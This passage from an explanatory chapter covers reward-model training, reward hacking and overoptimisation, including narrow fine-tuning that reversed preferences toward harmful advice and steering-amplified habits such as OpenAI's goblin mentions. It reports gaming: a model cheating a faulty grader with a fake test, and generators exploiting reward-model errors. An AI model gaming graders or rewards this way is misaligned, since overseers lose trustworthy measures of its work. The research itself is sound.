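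The drop from 37 to 3 matters more for steering the generator than for ranking two replies. A margin of 3 still predicts that people would choose the sound reply 95% of the time. But under the exact solution with β = 1, a margin of 37 multiplies the generator's odds of giving sound advice instead of harmful advice by a 17-digit number, while a margin of 3 multiplies them by 20. With the smaller margin, a generator that started with a strong tendency toward the harmful reply could keep that tendency.

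The scores also became less reliable. The average margin dropped from 2.8 standard deviations above zero before the politeness training to 1.3 afterwards. If the margins followed a bell curve, about 9% would be below zero, close to the 9.5% of pairs that the control ordered wrongly.

The geometry of the network explains how the margins shrank. The score is $w \cdot h$, which can also be written using the lengths of the two vectors and the angle α between them:

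$$r = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\alpha$$

The score is positive when the angle is below 90° and negative when it is above. In the unmodified Llama-based model, w has a length of about 0.99 and the average h has a length of about 145. Sound replies lie at 77.9° from w and score about 30 on average, while harmful replies lie at 92.8° and score about −7. The difference is the margin of 37.

| | Sound replies | Harmful replies |
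|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 77.9° | 92.8° |
| Politer medical replies | 89.9° | 91.1° |
| Harmful medical advice | 90.0° | 89.0° |
| Harmful financial advice | 90.3° | 88.9° |

Every kind of fine-tuning brought the two angles close to 90° and to each other, which Puri and Prakash call compression. In the politeness control, the sound replies stayed slightly closer to w, so the order did not change. In the versions trained on harmful advice, the harmful replies rotated past the sound ones and ended up little more than one degree closer to w, which reversed the order. The lengths of the vectors and w itself hardly changed.

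The compression came first. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the difference between the angles had shrunk by about 70%, but the reward model still preferred the sound reply in more than 90% of pairs. Sound and harmful replies also remained clearly different when the researchers averaged the vectors over every token of the reply. Most of the loss of distinction was at the last token, whose vector the reward model uses to compute its score.

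Puri and Prakash conclude that compression is a general effect of narrow fine-tuning, but their training settings may have contributed to it. They added a small term to the loss that pulls scores towards an average of zero. The politeness data contained only sound replies, which started with scores of about 30, so this term would have pushed their scores down whatever the labels were. The experiment is worth repeating without the term. They also don't show that compression is necessary for the preference to reverse. The Llama language model reversed its preferences under DPO while its vectors for sound and harmful replies moved further apart.

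The control was not perfectly neutral, because its politer replies were longer, hedged more and often left out specific causes or alternatives. The harmful replies in the test were also the more reassuring ones, and together these differences may explain some of the 9.5%. When the researchers updated all the model's parameters instead of a small added set, the control scored the harmful advice higher in 19.4% of pairs.

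Most of these results come from single runs with 1,000 pairs, and both reward models came from the same developer. Language models wrote all the advice, using similar instructions for training and testing. Puri and Prakash also did not train a generator on the altered scores, so they showed that the reward model's preferences change, but only made it plausible that a chatbot trained on those scores would change too. Their concern is still practical, because developers often use public reward models without knowing exactly how they were trained.

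### Why training finds the broad rule

A reward model could in principle have learned to prefer harmful advice only on medical questions. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), whose work Puri and Prakash summarize, studied why language models tend not to learn such narrow rules. They found that a model can learn the narrow solution if training penalizes changes in its behavior, measured by KL divergence. But the broad solution fits the training data better for a parameter change of the same size, and it is more robust to small disturbances to the parameters.

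This makes sense if the network already represents the difference between good and bad advice in much the same way across topics. Reversing that one preference is then a simple change. Limiting the reversal to medicine also requires the network to detect the topic, and training on 1,000 medical pairs doesn't favor this because the broad rule gets them all right. Adding pairs from other topics, with the sound reply preferred, would favor the narrower rule because the broad one would get those pairs wrong. Soligo and colleagues studied language models, so whether the same explanation holds for reward models remains to be tested, but Puri and Prakash's results are what we would expect if it does.

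### When a specialist works

Narrow data can be the right choice when a reward model will judge only the kind of reply it was trained on, because general reward models often miss distinctions that matter in a particular field. *PersRM-R1* (2025) describes a reward model that judges whether a text matches a particular person's writing style, using examples of that person's work. On two collections of writing, it was right about 94% of the time, while a general reward model of similar size scored 68% and 69%.

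It also scored 92.3% on genres missing from its training data. It probably succeeded here for the same reason it failed above: it learned a rule that extends beyond its training topics. In this case the rule was to compare a text with the examples provided, which is still correct when the genre changes.

Medicine also suits specialised reward models, because good medical judgements are expensive and general data contain few of them. *GFRIEND* (2025) built a medical preference set from an existing collection of patients' questions, mostly limiting it to a particular specialty or disease area. A model trained on this set could help rank answers in that area, but its scores for financial advice, or even for another branch of medicine, would need separate testing.

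A developer also has to keep unsuitable conversations away from the specialist reward model. Bai and colleagues tested software that detects out-of-distribution requests, and found that it could reject most strange and harmful requests after learning from few or no harmful examples. They suggested using the same approach to flag off-topic requests. A chatbot could use such a detector to send unfamiliar requests to a general reward model or a person.

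## How a narrow reward changes the chatbot's habits

Steering can turn a flaw in the score into a habit, as it did with the assistant that recommended therapy to anyone who seemed displeased. In another case at OpenAI, a generator trained to write positive text took every story to a wedding party, no matter how it began.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell this case in *AI Finds A Way*. It first appeared in a 2022 blog post. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, was at OpenAI when his team accidentally steered the generator too hard towards a reward model for positive sentiment. The plot usually reached the wedding in a reasonable way, but at least once the generator ended the current story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding party.

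Christiano explains that the reward model scored the sentiment of the continuation regardless of the prompt, so the same ending scored highest for every story. He adds that it was a weak predictor of sentiment and was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events.

A sentiment model's confidence matters because steering depends on the size of the score. Suppose readers find a wedding and a promotion equally happy, but the model gives the wedding a 99.9% probability of being positive and the promotion 95%. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, the wedding scores 6.9 and the promotion 2.9. Under the exact solution, steering multiplies the generator's odds of writing about a wedding instead of a promotion by about 53 when β = 1 and by about 2,800 when β = 0.5.

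Dharna and colleagues suggest instead that the people who labeled the data consistently favored wedding stories. Comparing weddings with other happy endings could help separate the two explanations, but the anecdote doesn't include such a comparison. The team also tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, so we don't know whether other prompts, such as a question about tax, would have led to weddings too.

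### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Steering can create a habit even when the score is accurate. Suppose two words are nearly interchangeable, and 51% of raters prefer the first. The correct margin is tiny, at 0.04. But *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that the ideal generator under the usual objective may still choose one of two such synonyms nearly all the time. If a share p of people prefer A to B, the exact solution gives:

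$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference model writes A and B equally often, the steered generator writes A this often:

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | practically 100% |

In practice, training usually stops before the generator reaches these percentages.

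Reinforcement learning also tends to strengthen the generator's existing habits. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of training, that a correct answer gains probability in proportion to its starting probability, so a correct answer that began at 20% gains ten times as much as one that began at 2%. The proof concerns correct answers to reasoning problems, but a high-scoring phrase that the generator already uses should have a similar advantage over one it rarely tries.

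An ordinary reward model scores each reply without access to the generator's replies to other people, so it cannot detect the resulting repetition, which may make a pleasant phrase tiresome.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) studied a possible example, the phrase "rather than" in language-processing papers. The phrase was seven times as frequent in 2026 as in 2019, and even more frequent in papers that GPT models wrote from real titles and abstracts. Two annotators, who did not know where each sentence came from, found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying. They seldom agreed on which ones, but each found at least one annoying use in about half of the 2026 papers.

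Raters in public preference datasets, some of them language models, favored replies with the phrase, and so did open reward models. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the habit is a side effect of training on comparisons, which can reward the phrase in a single reply but can't penalize its repetition across many replies. The evidence is consistent with this explanation, but they could not examine how companies trained the commercial models that use the phrase most.

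### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that lasted through several versions of the company's models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated.

ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the conversation) telling the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy replies made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy reply therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other replies did.

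Both the prompt and the training reward contributed to the quirkiness. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favored the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI does not say how large this preference was or how it built the reward, which may have been a model fitted to human comparisons, a rubric or something else. Steering can amplify a small preference in any of these.

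OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The same parameters produce both kinds of reply, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely after playful instructions can also make it more likely elsewhere. The Nerdy reward would not correct this, because it did not score replies written without the prompt.

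Reusing the model's replies as training data can spread the habit further. OpenAI describes this feedback loop:

1. The reward favors a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The generator uses the word more often in the replies it writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those replies as examples for fine-tuning.
5. The model learns from the examples to use the word even more readily.

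OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Recycled examples probably contributed, though OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5's own training also used the Nerdy reward.

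OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its programming agent, to reduce mentions of goblins. The instruction leaves the habit in the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the mentions back.

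### When a habit stays in its setting

A habit learned in one setting does not always spread to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small language models on replies that showed one of four behaviors, such as sycophancy or always mentioning a goblin. Each run used one of 15 system prompts, which gave them 120 fine-tuned models.

When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread to other prompts. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters mentioned goblins in 60% of replies under that prompt and 51% under other prompts. Training under more distinctive prompts tended to limit the habit to those prompts. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it adopts without instructions, which also influences its replies under other prompts. Training under a prompt close to the default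 would then change something that all the prompts share.

To test this, they compared the model's hidden vectors under each prompt with those under the default, before any fine-tuning. The further a prompt's vectors were from the default's, the more the habit was confined to that prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for the Llama model.

In the case most like OpenAI's, Zhao and colleagues taught a model to mention goblins under a prompt for a playful mentor. The habit did not spread as OpenAI's did, and goblin mentions were 62 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others. However, earlier training could make later habits spread more. After a model had learned to mention goblins under the default prompt, they taught it sycophancy under other prompts. The difference in sycophancy between the training prompt and the rest was 7.4 points, compared with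 20.7 without the goblin training, and a smaller difference means the habit spread more. Commercial models go through many rounds of training, so this may help explain why OpenAI's goblin habit spread. The comparison is loose, though, because Zhao and colleagues taught the habit with examples and OpenAI's began with a reward.

Zhao and colleagues also found that they could largely confine a habit to the training prompt by adding a KL penalty for changes in how the model replied under its default prompt. With this penalty, the Llama model still mentioned goblins in 64% of replies under the training prompt, but in only 6% under other prompts.

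They then tried a similar penalty in reinforcement learning, on programming problems with a faulty grader that accepted a fake test written by the model. The model cheated in 42–55% of its answers without the penalty, depending on the prompt, and in at most 0.2% with it. Under the training prompt, the model trained with the penalty solved 44.2% of the problems, compared with 38.0% before training and 45.4% after training without the penalty. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating but raised accuracy only to 40.7%. The accuracy figures varied considerably between runs, so the difference in cheating is the more reliable result.

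Useful behavior can spread too. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits such as truthfulness improved its models' behavior more broadly. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on an open 20-billion-parameter model but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

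### "Okay" and "galactic"

Baldo and colleagues measured how a language model's habits develop when developers steer it with a reward model. Besides their counselling chatbot, they trained a model to write short stories, using a reward model fitted to readers' preferences. The chatbot and the story writer started from the same 35-billion-parameter language model.

Separate benchmarks estimated quality. For counselling, one language model played a patient and another rated the conversation from 1 to 6. For stories, a language model gave scores that were converted to a scale of 0 to 100. In both tasks the reward model's score kept rising, while quality rose at first and then fell. Counselling quality peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and story quality peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8.

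The generator also became repetitive. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. By the end, nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. Of the five qualities in the counselling benchmark, natural, unrepetitive language fell the most, from 3.29 at the best point in training to 2.52 near the end.

In an example from Baldo and colleagues, a client says that conversations with an old friend aren't the same anymore. The steered generator opened with "Okay" and discussed the client's feelings, relationships and new life at length before asking what kind of connection would suit her now. A version trained with their remedy said that this made sense and asked what was most missing from the conversations.

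As with the goblins, training on one kind of text also changed text that the reward did not score. The reward model scored only the generator's replies, but the generator's habits also appeared in the reasoning it wrote before each reply. For instance, the share of reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum that the story prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

### Penalties written during training

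The remedy, called Dynalize, keeps the reward model but adds penalties for bad habits as they appear:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores. It looks for flaws in the replies that scored above average for their prompt.
2. If it finds the same flaw in replies to at least two prompts, it writes a short description, such as "asks two or more distinct questions in a single turn". The program adds this to a list of penalties unless the list already covers it.
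3. A smaller language model checks every new reply against the list, and the program subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each flaw.
4. The program drops a penalty when none of the replies it samples has that flaw.

The reward is therefore:

$$\text{reward} = \text{reward model's score} - 0.5 \times \text{number of listed flaws}$$

A reply that scores 2 but has three listed flaws gets a reward of 0.5, because each flaw subtracts 0.5. A flaw increases the generator's reward only if it adds more than 0.5 to the score.

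Over 200 steps, the process produced 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. Replies starting with "Okay" became more common, as before, until a penalty covered them. Some rarer habits disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones continued at a low level. Without penalties, over 90% of the final counselling replies had at least one of the listed flaws, and the average reply had more than four. With penalties, the average was below two.

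Quality also declined much less with penalties. Counselling quality peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, still above the best result from the reward model alone. Story quality peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. In both tasks the reward model's scores were lower with penalties, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have chosen the worse generator.

The same language model had written the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have favored the method. Baldo and colleagues had two other language models rate the counselling conversations again, and both preferred the version with penalties by at least as much as the first model had. But all the judges and patients were language models, so the results don't show how real clients would respond.

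The method requires more computation because another model must check every reply. It also cannot prevent a habit before it appears in the generator's replies. The checking model is given only one conversation at a time, so it has to penalize a phrase every time it appears, even if the phrase is only a problem when most replies use it. For example, one penalty applies to counsellors who introduce an observation with "tell me if this misses the mark", which is sometimes a sensible thing to say. The penalties depend on the preferences of the language model that writes them, so clinicians should probably review the list before a developer uses it for counselling.

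Baldo and colleagues tested whether simpler changes would make the penalties unnecessary. In the first test, the generator wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient. The reward model now received the earlier replies as input, so it might have scored repetition lower. Quality still rose and then fell, and some of the same habits appeared, including asking several questions at once.

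In the second test, they used the discovered flaws to retrain the reward model. They added about 15,000 new preference pairs to the original set of about 30,000 training examples. Each new pair contained a high-scoring reply with none of the listed flaws and another reply with at least one. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and steering with it led to the same decline in quality.

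Most of the new habits were different, such as ending a conversation with a single word or fragment like "Night." Many of the original penalties concerned padding, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to favor replies that were too short. Correcting known flaws did not keep the generator from developing others, and the accuracy test did not reveal them in advance.

### Where variety disappears

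A generator's replies to the same prompt can become too similar even without an obvious catchphrase. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compared reviews of 742 books by people and by several older language models, scoring each review's sentiment from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). People's average scores for different books covered the whole range, but those from Meta's Llama-2-chat were mostly above 0.85. Making the models choose words more randomly, or asking them to write as particular people, did not solve the problem. Some narrowing was useful, as in programming, where the models' solutions used fewer methods than people's but were more often correct and efficient.

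Preference training is only one cause of the loss of variety in replies. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss at each training stage in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published every stage of training. They generated 16 replies to each prompt and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The table shows changes as a percentage of the original model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

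| | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning version | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruction version | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning version lost most of its variety while learning from examples written by two other models. The instruction version had examples from more sources and lost more during preference training with DPO. These results show that fine-tuning on narrow examples can remove variety before preference training starts, which is another reason to be cautious about reusing a generator's own replies as examples. The reinforcement learning used checkable rewards, so the results don't show how much variety a learned reward model would remove.

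In story writing, the reasoning and instruction versions both lost 63% of their variety, but a language model rated their stories better than the original model's more than 97% of the time. The versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their variety, and their stories were rated better only about half the time. A reader comparing single stories would choose those from the narrower models and notice the lost variety only after reading several.

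Replies do not always become less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the data, they can even be more varied than the human writing they should match. But it also describes evidence that raters tend to prefer replies to which a model without preference training assigns a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that predicted these raters' judgements perfectly would therefore still favor conventional replies, and collecting more judgements from them would not remove the bias.

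## What happens when the score is optimised too hard

A reward model's score for a reply is the reply's true value plus an error. Optimising a dialogue system for high scores therefore favours both replies that deserve them and replies that the reward model overrates. The harder developers optimise, the more overrated replies the system writes.

The generator in the earlier example can write only three replies, which the reward model scores 0 (A), 1 (B) and 3 (C). If careful raters would value A at 0, B at 1 and C at −1, the reward model is right about A and B but overrates C by 4 points. This error hardly matters before steering, because the generator rarely writes C.

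| | Share of C | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| β = 2 | 3% | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| β = 1 | 11% | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| β = 0.5 | 54% | 1.99 | −0.15 |

Gentle steering helps because it mostly replaces A with B. The true value peaks at about 0.48, near β = 1.3. Harder steering mostly adds C, and by β = 0.5 the average reply is worse than before steering, although its score is nearly five times as high. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

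Best-of-n sampling has the same problem. The average true value falls from 0.84 with 6 draws to 0.70 with 16, 0.05 with 64 and −0.27 with 100.

In *Over Optimization*, another chapter of the textbook, Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting to the training examples. An overoptimised generator can earn high scores on new prompts too, because the fault is in the score. The training run therefore appears to be going well, and only a separate measure of quality shows the decline.

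### Which errors cause a decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what happens when the errors are pure noise. If true values and errors are independent, both follow bell curves, and the errors average zero, then for replies with a given score:

$$\text{expected gain in true value} = \text{gain in score} \times \frac{\text{variance of true values}}{\text{variance of true values} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

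When the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is real improvement, so steering harder would still make the replies better.

A decline requires errors that get worse as the replies become more unusual. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps favoring length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues expected such errors to be the main cause of the declines they measured. They did not expect their generators to be capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, and they warned that their results might not hold for models that were.

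Optimising an imperfect score doesn't always make replies worse. If C were truly worth 2, a score of 3 would still be wrong, but harder steering would keep improving the average reply. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes research that found four possible patterns for best-of-n and similar methods: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. It is sensible to expect overoptimisation when a reward model is fitted to limited data, but it is not logically inevitable, so Lambert's description of it as "fundamental and unavoidable" with learned rewards is too strong.

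### Measuring the turning point

Finding where quality peaks requires far more judgements than researchers can usually afford to collect from people. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They steered generators with the smaller models' scores and measured the results with the gold model.

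They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues had found that the reward model's own score rises in roughly a straight line with d for much of training. Their explanation is that, near the start, doubling a small change to the generator doubles the gain in score but quadruples the KL divergence.

The gold score rose and then fell, and two formulas fitted it well:

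$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

R is the gain in gold score since the start. The number a sets how fast steering helps, and b sets how fast that benefit shrinks. Each method has its own a and b. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. The reinforcement learning formula for R must be wrong very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

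With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 draws. Halving b doubles the best possible gain, but reaching it takes a KL divergence of 16, or about 24 million draws.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They also varied the experiment in several ways:

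- **Larger reward models** gave higher gold scores and later peaks. For reinforcement learning, a hardly depended on the reward model's size, while b shrank steadily as size increased.
- **More comparisons** also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Going through the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, while four times as much data improved it substantially.
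- **A larger generator** started from a higher gold score and gained less from steering. Generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, though it eventually reached a higher gold score. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

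### What a stand-in cannot show

The gold model defines quality in this experiment, so its mistakes do not show up in the results. If raters had preferred answers that only looked correct, the gold model would have learned the same preference, and a generator that produced more of those answers would appear to improve. Gao and colleagues call this a second source of overoptimisation, and their experiment leaves it out. The small reward models may also share some of the gold model's errors because they have the same architecture. Real quality could therefore peak earlier than the gold score.

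In a related test, Bai and colleagues split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained the generator against the first model and used the second only to score its replies. The two models' scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model gave higher scores than the second. Some of the later gain in score was therefore specific to the first model, though the test doesn't show that the replies got worse.

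Larger reward models were more robust in this test. When Bai and colleagues steered small generators with equally small reward models, their largest reward model eventually gave the results low scores. They did not consider the test conclusive, because the two halves of the data could produce the same errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add that both reward models started from language models with the same pre-training data, which makes shared errors more likely. The test may therefore have missed part of the problem.

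### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that quality still rises and then falls. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

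Moderate changes from the reference model improved the summaries, but larger changes made them worse. With a weak penalty, the model was often at its best after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, although a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. The largest was less prone to decline, and showed little or none with IPO.

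These methods have a similar weakness because the generator's probabilities act as its score. The loss depends only on the replies in the preference pairs, so training can raise the probability of replies that no rater has seen, and nothing in the data corrects this. The models' accuracy at ranking preference pairs was also little help in choosing a version, since it was almost unrelated to the quality of the summaries.

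### Larger reward models and more data since 2025

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested reward models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to see whether larger ones would delay the decline. The reward models read two replies and picked the better one, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning, instead of scoring each reply. Their choices were used to train generators to write stories through repeated rounds of DPO on new replies. A gold model with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, rated the results.

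With a 4-billion-parameter generator, judges that answered immediately gave better results as their size increased, even when they were larger than the generator. The best version trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge was rated 231 Elo points above the best version trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge, which means the gold model would prefer its stories about 79% of the time. Judges that wrote out their reasoning improved less consistently with size, and the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

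Ratings still tended to fall from their peak before training ended. The average drop was 60 points with judges that answered immediately and 130 with judges that reasoned first. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 4-billion-parameter generator's rating peaked around step 320 of about 460, but the 8-billion-parameter generator's peaked around step 130. A larger generator may find a judge's errors sooner, though Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause. With judges that answered immediately, the best runs peaked within the last 40 steps, so measuring how long a larger judge delays the decline would require longer training.

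The gold ratings also didn't reflect an obvious fault. In one of the higher-rated runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. When another large language model compared stories produced by training with the two kinds of judge, it chose those from the immediate-answer judge in only 42 of 80 cases, too close to an even split to confirm the gold model's ranking. The experiment is good evidence that larger judges lead to stories this gold model rates highly, but weaker evidence that people would like them.

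In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the best achievable result depends on the number of comparisons. Their 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws and recorded the highest gold score for each reward model.

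At every reward model size, the gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On such a curve, half the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is reached by about 10,000. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit for a simplified model of the problem:

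$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread of true values, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M replies, so they include at most about N = 2pM relevant ones. If true values follow a bell curve, the best of N replies is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above average, and even a perfect choice among them can't exceed that. Once K is greater than ln N, a larger KL divergence cannot raise this limit.

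This suggests that developers should raise the limit on KL divergence with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons would justify raising it by only about 0.7 nats, which allows roughly twice as many draws in best-of-n. The proof assumes that one reply's quality reveals nothing about another's, but real reward models learn rules that apply to many replies. The experiment also added data by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, so some of the benefit probably came from covering more topics.

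### KL penalties and stopping early

Gao and colleagues found that generators trained with and without a KL penalty had about the same gold score at any given KL divergence, although the penalty raised the score from the small reward model. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Lambert, by contrast, describes a higher penalty as reducing overoptimisation even at the same KL divergence.

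A strong penalty can also prevent useful changes. When Raychev and colleagues reduced β from 0.1 to 0.002, the best gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 among the runs with recorded KL divergence. The smallest β they tried gave the best result, so they did not find out how low it could safely go.

Stopping early requires no extra training, but developers need to know when quality has peaked. They can't use the score that steers the generator to find the peak, because it kept rising after quality had peaked in the counselling and story-writing runs by Baldo and colleagues. The most direct test is to have people compare versions saved during training, but this is slow. A second reward model is faster, though it helps only if it does not share the first one's errors.

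### Asking several reward models

An ensemble combines scores from several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose three models agree on A and B but give C scores of 3, 1 and −1. C's average is 1, which ties it with B. Taking the lowest score gives −1, which is correct. A third option is to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested these options with a gold model in place of raters. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, neither the lowest score nor the penalised average led to overoptimisation, but the plain average did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the penalised average both reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

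Running several reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs less, in which one network has three final layers, each producing its own score. It achieved gold scores similar to those of three separate models.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles after using human comparisons instead of a gold model's labels. They pre-trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random numbers that set the starting parameters and selected the text, and trained five reward models from each. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the largest reward models were all about 69% accurate. But when two with different pre-training each chose the best of 16 replies, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reward models with the same pre-training chose the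 same reply more often, which makes them less useful as an ensemble.

Summaries that a single large reward model chose by best-of-n beat the unsteered generator's summaries 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pre-training and 90% for one whose members were pre-trained separately. A larger reward model trained on the same human data made these comparisons. In reinforcement learning, this larger model seldom detected a decline with the separately pre-trained ensembles. A language model that had not seen the preference data detected declines more often, which suggests that the larger reward model shared some of the ensembles' errors.

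All members of an ensemble shared some errors. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies used a list format. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the generator's replies did. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the members' scores can differ for replies close to the training data but wrongly agree for very different ones, because all the members extend the same pattern. If all three models in the example above gave C a 3, the lowest score would also be 3.

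*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion mathematically. Adding members to an ensemble removes independent errors, but if the members share a bias, steering approaches the ideal generator for the biased score. An ensemble should therefore be more useful if its members differ in their preference data and raters as well as their random numbers.

### One model that represents its uncertainty

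Duan and colleagues tried to make a single reward model harder to exploit. Their Bayesian model describes a reply by a set of factors, such as step-by-step instruction, and multiplies each factor's strength by a weight that is the same for all replies. Strengths and weights can't be negative, and training pushes many of them towards zero. They wanted each score to depend on a few properties that matter across the data instead of many weak clues.

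The experiments used reward models with about 2 billion parameters, trained on 40,000 comparisons, to pick the best of up to 405 sampled replies (best-of-n). A 7-billion-parameter reward model was the gold standard. With one of the two language models tested, the ordinary reward model gave its chosen replies higher scores than the Bayesian model gave its own, but the gold model rated the ordinary model's choices lower. The Bayesian model's choices continued to do well as the number of samples increased.

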